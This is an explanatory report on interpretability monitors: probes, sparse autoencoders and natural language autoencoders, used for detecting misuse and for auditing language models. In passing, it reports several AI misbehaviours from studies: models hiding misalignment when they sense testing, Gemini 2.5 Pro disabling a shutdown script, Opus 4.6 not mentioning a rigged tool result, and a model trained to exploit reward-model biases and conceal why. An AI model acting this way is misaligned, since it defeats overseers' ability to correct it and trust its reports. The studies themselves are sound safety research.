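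A probe that works on stored files still has to work inside the software that serves the model. To save time, this software processes many users' requests together, and the position of each user's tokens in the calculation changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that a company that wants to monitor live traffic has to modify the serving code, keep track of which activations belong to which user, and make sure that a fault in the probe doesn't stop the service. The paper's tool, also called Undercurrent, does these jobs for two widely used software packages, and the company supplies its own probes. Many companies could share this software even if they never shared a monitor.

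Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured how much a probe slowed a live system. They work at Reflection AI, which makes the language model Beam, and their probe checks every token of users' requests and Beam's replies. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, whereas Beam uses 23 billion for each token, so it adds very little arithmetic. The slowdown was small, but larger than the added arithmetic would suggest. With 64 users at once, a probe that shared Beam's four graphics processors (GPUs) reduced the system's output by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU just for the probe, output fell by 0.6%. But this setup needs 25% more GPUs, so sharing gave more output per GPU.

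A high test score doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a monitor's near-perfect score didn't mean it had identified malicious content. In another case, a monitor predicted failures well, but its interventions made an AI agent less successful. Builders therefore have to test the whole system, including what happens after an alarm.

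### Labelled data and upkeep

Most of the cost of a monitor is human labour. If an expert spent ten minutes on each of the 1,928 short attack prompts in Google's training set, labelling them would take about 320 hours, or eight weeks for one person. Somebody also has to write the labelling policy and collect new examples when people find new ways to misuse the model.

Alfano and colleagues used language models for most of this work. One program played the attacker in simulated sessions with AI agents, and the team added real usage data and examples bought from two vendors. A language model then divided each conversation into chunks containing one request, action or explanation, and worked through a fixed set of policy questions to decide whether each chunk was harmful. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk got no label. This produced more than a million labelled chunks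 for training, and accuracy was still improving when the dataset reached that size.

With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a much larger language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. This comparison somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks (10.8%, against 7.2% for Kimi K3). The two were almost equally good at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm (94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3). The probe's main advantage was in finding where the harm occurred, which matters if the system is meant to interrupt only the harmful part.

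The probe did worse on real use than on simulated sessions. In the simulated data, it detected 97.8% of harmful conversations and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones. In the deployment data, it detected 92.5% and flagged 6.9%, and with stricter thresholds detection fell to 72.7%. A team that buys or generates all its examples may therefore misjudge how well its monitor will perform, and deployment data is the hardest kind for an outsider to obtain.

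Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI have each developed probes for detecting misuse. Each probe works only on the model it was trained on, and a new version of that model may require retraining. Reflection AI's probe also applies a single policy on cyber misuse, so a monitor to detect help with biological weapons would need its own policy, examples and tests. The labelled text is easier to reuse. Some of the conversations that Alfano and colleagues used came from other models, and they ran the text through Beam to get the activations. Two companies with similar policies could share their examples even though neither could use the other's probe.

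### Monitors in banking and retail

Companies that don't develop their own models have also experimented with monitors. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a method from the bank Barclays for AI agents that can use outside tools, for example to look up market data or place a trade. Just before the agent acts, one probe predicts whether it needs a tool, and another predicts whether the risk of its next action is low, medium or high. Both probes use latents from public dictionaries for gpt-oss 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

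The first probe was right 75.3% of the time on gpt-oss and 71.4% on Gemma. The second scored 90.3% and 88.5%. Most actions in the test were low-risk, so a monitor that always answered "low" would have scored nearly as well, at 88.8% and 86.7%. The second probe correctly identified about 70% of the high-risk actions on each model, which is a more useful measure than overall accuracy. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the dictionaries because an auditor can see which latents contributed to a warning. They trained and tested the method on public data and report no use of it inside the bank. They found that the thresholds need resetting for a new set of tools.

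*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another financial monitor, which looks for false answers to questions about company finances. It ranks answers so that people can check the most doubtful ones first, and it is most useful when the model sounds confident. The tests covered only numerical answers from models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A bank could use the monitor only with a model that the bank runs itself.

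A company that uses a closed model can partly get around this restriction with a second, open model. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor for the Japanese technology company Rakuten, which wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. The messages pass through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model running alongside the main one, and a probe reads the small model's activations. This works for personal data because the message contains all the information needed to detect it. The probe wouldn't reveal what the main model was doing internally.

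Goodfire trained its own dictionary on English and Japanese text and built the probe on top of it. For privacy reasons, it trained the probe only on artificial examples. The company reports an F1 score of 96% for the probe, compared with 51% when the same small model was asked to find the personal data. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.) Goodfire also claims that the probe costs 10 to 500 times less than large language models with comparable accuracy, although its customer page gives the range as 15 to 500.

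Goodfire acknowledges that an ordinary text classifier, smaller than Llama and trained for the same task, did as well as the probe or better, depending on how strictly one counts a match. Goodfire still favors the probe because, once the small model it reads is running, a company can add more probes for other kinds of data at very little extra cost. Rakuten put the monitor into use, and Goodfire calls this the first known business application of SAEs to language model safeguards.

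Investors seem to expect demand for this kind of work to grow. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, about two and a half times the $59 million of backing mentioned on its customer page. This is only indirect evidence of demand for monitors, because Goodfire also promotes interpretability as a way to design new models, and investors may have been paying for that.

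## Testing whether a general dictionary does the job

Google's cyber-misuse probes and Rakuten's privacy filter are built for detection, which means recognising a property that someone has already specified. A hospital or bank may also want a tool for discovery, which gives people a chance of noticing problems that nobody has thought of.

A probe can only detect a concept someone has already chosen, while a dictionary, whose concepts nobody chose in advance, could in principle be used for both detection and discovery. Ahsan and Wallace looked for race in discharge notes, which is detection, and found that the top latent also responded to cocaine use, which is closer to discovery. Funders of large public dictionaries are probably hoping for findings like the one about cocaine, but most of the careful tests so far concern detection.

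### Detecting a known property

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. Researchers still had reason to expect dictionaries to make good detectors. A probe on raw activations can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. If all the harmful examples are instructions and all the harmless ones are questions, the probe may just learn to tell instructions from questions. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer accidental patterns available, so it might work better on unfamiliar text.

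Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B with Google's first suite of public dictionaries, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they took the activation at the last token of every example and found the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They trained a simple classifier, the SAE probe, on those latents and compared it with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

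If researchers try dozens of SAE probes and report the best test score, some probes will look better than ordinary methods by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose whichever ordinary method did best on validation data for each task and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added the SAE probes to the options and chose again. If dictionaries help, the average test score should rise. They chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

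Those tasks had up to 1,024 training examples with balanced classes, which suits an ordinary probe, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and randomly flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. When the test text differed from the training text, where a dictionary should have helped most, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

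One of these failures occurred on a task to recognise the phrase "living room". The dictionary had a latent that its description linked to mentions of living rooms, and on English text the latent had an AUC of 0.99. After translation into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, not far above chance, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. It detected an English phrase, though a user who trusted the description would have expected it to detect the concept.

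A weak comparison can also make dictionaries look better than they are. Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on biology text when the probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary methods also included an attention probe on the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%. The drop is only about half a dozen datasets, but that is more than half of the SAE probes' wins.

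To see whether better dictionaries might change the result, the researchers compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, including the Matryoshka design that Google later used for Gemma Scope 2. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a narrower test with more obvious safety value. In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted to do harm. Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They modified others with an instruction that made the request harmless, such as asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came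 from different sources and included jailbreaks and instructions that were not in the training prompts.

A linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, and the best single latent did worse. An SAE probe using five or more latents was also nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but it lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction lost some useful information.

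The cause isn't clear. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the dictionary could represent the model fairly well and still make a poor detector. Or the concept may exist and the SAE failed to learn it. Either way, someone buying a monitor would get a poor detector. Together with the results from the 113 tasks, this is good evidence that a buyer with labelled examples should start with a probe.

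### Is detection a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought these experiments were a poor test of dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, because the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought it would be fairer to let a person read the latents' descriptions and remove the latents that shouldn't matter.

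Marks gave the example of a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies partly on gender. With a dictionary, a person can find the gender latents and switch them off, without a dataset in which gender and occupation are unrelated. He conceded that deleting gendered words also works well here, so the task was easier than he had thought. But he still expects dictionaries to be useful when people know the problem and can't get data that isolates it. He estimates that only about 35% of the value of interpretability comes from problems that nobody anticipated.

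Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since a team with the money for interpretability could usually spend it on creating the missing data. This probably varies by deployment, since a company can write thousands of artificial messages containing phone numbers, but a hospital can't easily create realistic patient records in which race is unrelated to medical history.

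The DeepMind researchers replied that they would have accepted a dictionary that came close to a probe, and that harmful intent is something people want to detect. The size of the gap worried them, as did failures on other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They decided to put less work into SAEs but still recommended them for investigating mysterious behaviour.

By late 2025 this had grown into a general policy that the team called pragmatic interpretability. Its members had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that this work taught them little about whether SAEs were useful. They recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first. In their experience, dictionaries are good for unsupervised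 discovery, but someone with a specific question is better off building a dataset for it.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the approach with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown misaligned behaviour in 0% of certain safety tests, apparently because it could often tell it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only that one direction, and SAEs did no better at finding it.

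Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and change the prompt, without examining activations. The DeepMind team studied a setting in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down. The model's reasoning led them to suspect that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made it clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

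*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, supports the change but finds a gap in it. The team warns that a proxy task can stop tracking the real goal but doesn't explain how a researcher would notice. A funder has the same problem with the detection results, which show that dictionaries add little when labelled examples exist. A funder who mainly cares about surprises needs a different test.

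### Discovering an unknown problem

Dictionaries have helped researchers find faults in their data. While preparing the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. One seemed to represent question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other accidental clues before training any probes, and isn't sure it would have noticed the problem without the dictionary. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the study somewhat understates what the dictionary contributed.

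Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI writing. A latent for punctuation separated the two surprisingly well, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But an ordinary probe revealed the same fault. When the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, punctuation got the highest scores. The dictionary was more convenient, since Neuronpedia already shows the texts that activate each latent.

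An auditing game is a harder test. One team trains a hidden problem into a model, and another person or an AI agent tries to find it. Anthropic built the best-known example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained it on fictional documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide the reason. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting known flaws in reward models, not just that it adds chocolate to recipes.

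*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning this game. Semantic search retrieves training documents by meaning, so an auditor who types "reward model" can find the fictional study. The SAE helped when its training text included the fictional documents, but an SAE trained without them didn't lead the agents to the answer. This is a bad sign for public dictionaries, since outsiders would use them because they don't have a developer's training data, and an auditor who has that data can search it without a dictionary.

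### Turning activations into text

A newer general tool does better at this game. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. Most of the team works at Anthropic, and Subhash Kantamneni earlier co-led the study of 113 detection tasks.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation x and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation:

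z = verbalizer(x)

x̂ = reconstructor(z)

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

An SAE compresses the activation into a small number of active latents, while an NLA compresses it into text of at most about 500 tokens. The NLA's reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. Its verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to accurate reconstructions. If "a surgeon is working on a heart valve" gives a reconstruction error of 0.2 and "a mechanic is repairing an engine" gives 0.9, training makes the verbalizer favor the surgeon description.

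The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trains both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this training, the text explains 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%, for an FVU of 20–40%. The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

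The descriptions can still be wrong. They sometimes include quotations that aren't in the text, or name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specific details, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. The team therefore uses NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which it then tests by other means.

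### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word didn't seem to be the cause, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

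In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how dictionary latents influence one another and the final answer. Latents for "ends with 91" were active from the start and had more influence than those for the tool's result. The dictionary was useful here for checking an idea that came from the NLA.

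The researchers also used the NLA to measure how often Opus 4.6 registered that it was being tested without saying so. For each transcript, they used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response, and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was under 1% for conversations from users who had allowed training on their data.

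These rates are better for comparing tests than as absolute figures, because checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise them. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA method found awareness less often than the model mentioned it openly, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But the comparisons make sense, since the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests that the researchers rewrote to look more like real use.

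Now that people know to look for test awareness, the task is to detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes might measure it just as well at far lower cost. A buyer could handle other problems the same way, using an expensive general tool to find them and a cheap specific one to watch for them.

### How the tools compare in audits

For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that contained none of the fictional documents. AI agents then investigated the altered Haiku model with different sets of tools. Without access to the training data, agents won 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. It didn't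 reliably raise the win rate in any combination of tools.

Plain text search did very well when the agent could search only the early training text, which contained the fictional documents. The agent often found them almost immediately, and the NLA didn't improve on this. When the agent could also search data from later stages of training, it spent most of its time on that data and won less often, and the NLA helped.

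A failure rate of at least 85% means nobody could rely on the NLA alone. The NLA had two advantages that an outside auditor might lack. It started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study even though its training text did not. The team also placed it at a layer where earlier research had found signs of reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the concept behind them. The researchers had also changed the earlier game's grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but probably favours the NLA.

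Results from a single game may not carry over to others. *AuditBench* (2026) therefore uses 56 models with hidden behaviours and measures how much each tool helps an AI investigator. Tools that read activations, including SAEs, sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, which only send text to the model and read its replies.

Anthropic also tried a task in which AI agents had to work out the reasons for a model's behaviour. Some agents had only the transcript. Others could also make five requests to one of three activation-reading tools, including an NLA, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. Agents with any of these tools did no better than agents with only the transcript, in tests with two target models and agents from three model families. The NLA sometimes gave useful information, but apparently too rarely to raise the overall score. In one case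 it showed that the model expected a random number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent trace an error to misleading parameter names.

These results weaken the case for a large public dictionary as a discovery tool, but they don't rule it out. Implanted behaviours may be easier to find through conversation than problems that arise on their own, and methods that rely on a model's replies could fail if the model gets better at hiding things. Still, a funder who wants a general discovery tool now has to consider NLAs as well as dictionaries. Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts them, so NLAs can be public tools too.

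The main drawback of NLAs is how much compute they need. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. At 500 tokens per description, an NLA would have to generate about 5 million tokens to describe every token of a 10,000-token conversation. An SAE or probe can run on every token of live traffic, but an NLA would need an impractical amount of compute to do the same.

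### General and domain-trained dictionaries

If a public dictionary lacks the concepts a user needs, the user can train another on text from their own field. This doesn't necessarily take much data. O'Neill and colleagues trained each of their medical SAEs on 49 million tokens, less than 1% of the 8 billion that Google used for most SAEs in its first suite. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance and scored higher on loss recovered.

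O'Neill and colleagues also studied what the SAEs failed to reconstruct. If a linear formula can predict much of the error from the original activation, the dictionary has probably missed directions it could have learned. On medical text, the medical SAEs left a smaller error than Google's SAEs, and a linear formula could predict less of it. The team concludes that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires.

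That goes further than the evidence. The comparison used medical text, which the medical SAEs had trained on and which was only part of the training mix for Google's. A medical dictionary of the same size has to leave out some of what a general one covers, so it would probably do worse on legal letters or computer code. Training also used 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, which left little unseen text for testing.

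A better reconstruction may not be more useful. O'Neill and colleagues used F1 to score how well a description predicts when its latent is active. The ten medical latents they present as examples average 0.95, and so do the nine from Google's dictionary, which include latents for "often" and "get". A latent that responds to one common word is easy to describe, but a doctor would learn nothing from it. The researchers call for more experiments on practical benefits.

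Smith and colleagues tested this kind of specialisation on a practical task. Google had trained its original dictionaries for the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B on general web text, so the team trained them further on conversations with the model. The specialised dictionaries were clearly better than the originals at detecting harmful intent. Their best single latent sometimes came close to the linear probe, but the dictionaries never matched it. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the dictionary's training text made no significant difference.

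The method of specialising matters as well. An earlier experiment on the small model Gemma 2B compared three ways of adapting a general dictionary to school and college textbooks, with between 1 million and 10 million tokens per subject:

- Fine-tuning: continue training the general dictionary on the textbooks.
- Starting again: train a small new dictionary on the textbooks alone.
- An add-on: keep the general dictionary and train a small second one on whatever it fails to reconstruct.

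In the toy model from earlier, the token "patient" had the activation (3, 0.4), and the general dictionary returned (3, 0). The add-on has to reconstruct the remainder, (0, 0.4). If it succeeds, the two outputs add up to the original activation. The add-on doesn't need to learn "heart disease" again, so it can use all its latents for what the general dictionary missed.

Fine-tuning the general dictionary and training a new one from scratch both scored slightly better on loss recovered than the add-on. But fine-tuning hardly changed the latents. The same passages still activated them most strongly, so descriptions based on those passages would be the same. The add-on's latents activated less often on ordinary web text and were less like those of the general dictionary. In a blind comparison, two people examined 200 random latents from the add-ons and 200 from the new dictionaries. They marked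 22 of the add-on latents as especially good, compared with 7 of the others.

The experiment used one small model and two raters, so it can't show which method is best. But it suggests a way to combine shared and specific work. A funder could pay for one general dictionary, and each hospital or bank could train a small add-on for its own text. The general dictionary would then be useful even to people who find its latents too broad.

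Work on image models also suggests that general dictionaries work less well on data unlike their training data. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that connects images with text, after fine-tuning for particular kinds of image. The less those images resembled the everyday photographs in ImageNet, the less accurately a general SAE reconstructed CLIP's activations. CLIP also classified images less accurately when it used those reconstructions. Retraining the SAE on the new images and the adapted model recovered much of the lost accuracy.

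The SAE was retrained with both the new images and the new weights, and the comparison didn't include a retrained SAE for the original CLIP, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the images alone. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, found that concept activations changed only slightly when they adapted CLIP by a lighter method, so the images may matter more than the weights in some cases.

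A narrow dictionary's more basic weakness for discovery is that its latents depend on its training text, and nobody can choose text to cover a problem they haven't imagined. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on general text had no latents for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on conversations did. A dictionary trained on medical exam questions could easily have a latent for every common fracture but none for the model flattering the user or recognising that it is being tested. A hospital that replaced its general dictionary with a medical one might learn more about how the model represents disease but be less likely to notice that the model tells doctors what they want to hear.

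### A test for buyers

A buyer can test whether a dictionary is worth paying for before buying it. This takes some labelled data, access to the model's activations and a few people's time.

1. Choose one property that matters in the deployment and label several hundred real examples. Set aside those from a different department, language or month. Train an ordinary probe, an attention probe and an SAE probe on the rest, and ask a language model to judge the same texts. Choose each tool's settings without looking at the examples set aside, then score every tool on them once. With 200 harmful examples and a detection rate of about 90%, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points either way, so a 2-point lead means very little.

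2. Ask someone outside the team to collect about ten problems that the investigators don't know about. Some can be past incidents, and others can be behaviours trained into a copy of the model. At least half should have nothing to do with the buyer's field. Give one group the transcripts, the ability to question the model and a text search tool. Give another group all of this plus the dictionary, and the same number of hours. Count the problems that each group confirms and the false leads that it follows, then swap the groups and repeat with new problems, in case one group is simply more skilled.

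3. If the general dictionary helps, repeat the second step with a domain-trained dictionary and with the two together. Keep separate counts for problems inside and outside the field, because a domain dictionary could improve the first count while making the second worse.

If the dictionary doesn't help in either of the first two steps, the buyer can skip the third and spend the money on labelled examples.

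## Checking whether a finding can be reproduced

Suppose a hospital's investigators use a dictionary and conclude that the hospital's assistant relies on patients' race. Somebody else should check this before the hospital acts on it. They could run the same notes through the same dictionary to see whether the same latent is active, or train a new dictionary to see whether it has a similar latent. They could also check without a dictionary, by changing the patient's race in the notes and comparing the assistant's answers. A finding can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

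### Rerunning an analysis on the same dictionary

A public dictionary makes it easy to repeat an analysis exactly. Its weights don't change after release, so a latent's number always refers to the same direction. Researchers can identify a latent precisely by giving the model, layer, site, dictionary and latent number. A description isn't enough, because several latents may have similar descriptions and anyone can rewrite them. With those details, anyone with clinical notes can test the same "vehicle maintenance" latent that Ahsan and Wallace did. An exact rerun also needs the same text, which a hospital often can't publish.

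Rerunning an analysis catches mistakes in code and reporting, but it can't show that a latent stands for anything in the model. A latent that is only an accident of the dictionary's training will still appear every time someone loads the same dictionary file.

### Whether a new dictionary has the same latents

If a dictionary reflects the model's own concepts, retraining it with a different random seed should change little except the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed.

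They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.8 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6. Pairing A1 with B1, the most similar pair, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0.

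Paulo and Belrose did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

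Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. A single published dictionary therefore probably lacks some meaningful latents that training with another seed would have produced.

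The overlap rose with longer training but fell when the dictionary was larger or had more active latents per token, so a very large public dictionary would probably be harder to reproduce. SAEs with an older design, which penalises the total strength of the latents instead of keeping the K largest, overlapped more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. They also learned from Google's team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite had the same seed, so some of the similarity between its dictionaries may come from starting at the same point.

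### Measuring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They want researchers to report how consistent their dictionaries are, and propose a measure that averages the similarity of all matched pairs:

consistency = (1/n) × Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of latents, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder directions of matched latents from two training runs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia 160M's residual stream, scored about 0.80.

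The two results conflict less than they seem to. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half the latents would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold. The dictionaries also differed in size and were trained on activations from different places in the model. For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues picked the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

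The average also hides a large difference between common and rare latents. Average similarity was 0.51 for latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. This matters for safety because the behaviour an auditor most wants to find may be very rare in ordinary text.

Song and colleagues argue that consistency would also save labour, since people could reuse one dictionary's descriptions in the next. To test this, they had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how similar the descriptions of matched latents were. The ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs of latents with a similarity above about 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

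Song and colleagues accept that early exploration doesn't need stable latents, but they don't extend this to claims about causes or safety. In their experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, an SAE with twice as many latents as features recovered the features well (0.95), but two runs agreed less with each other (0.77). Several latents could fit the same feature, and the latents learned differed between runs. Low consistency is therefore a warning about individual latents, but it doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong.

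### Which latents recur

A user who wants to cite one latent needs to know how reproducible that latent is, not the average across latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

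Switching off a group of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Taken together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of the activations in every run. Similarly, one person can describe any location on a map using north and east, and another can do so using north-east and south-east. The two dictionaries may contain the same information while sharing almost none of their individual directions. This is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but it doesn't help someone whose report depends on one latent.

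Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. A funder could use this method to build a more dependable public dictionary, but would have to train several dictionaries first.

It may be possible to identify the stable latents with less compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After training on a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and only 3% when 256 were active.

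The researchers then tried to predict stability from six statistics that can be computed from a single SAE, such as how often a latent is active and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. With 64 active latents, the six statistics together gave an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for frequency alone. The best single statistic was crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUC of 0.816. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. To check that the matches were real, they compared when the latents were active and found that matched pairs were mostly active on the same tokens.

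The predictor worked almost as well on Pythia 410M, with an AUC of 0.819. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance (0.414) because one statistic varied far more there than in Pythia, but it reached 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics. If the predictor also works on larger models, the publisher of an existing dictionary could attach a stability estimate to every latent without any retraining. So far it has been tested only on TopK SAEs for small models, whereas Google's public dictionaries use JumpReLU and mostly cover larger ones.

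### Small training sets

A further problem with deployment-specific dictionaries is that their builders often have less text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on 50 million tokens usually scored about as well as the reference on loss recovered. But for one common design on Gemma 2 2B, only 29% of their latents closely matched a latent in the reference, and the share was 2% for SAEs trained on 5 million tokens.

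O'Neill and colleagues trained each of their medical SAEs on 49 million tokens. Medical text is narrower than web text, so less of it may be enough to learn stable latents, but good reconstruction scores can't show whether it is. A hospital that trains its own dictionary should train it at least twice before relying on any single latent.

### Different readings from the same dictionary

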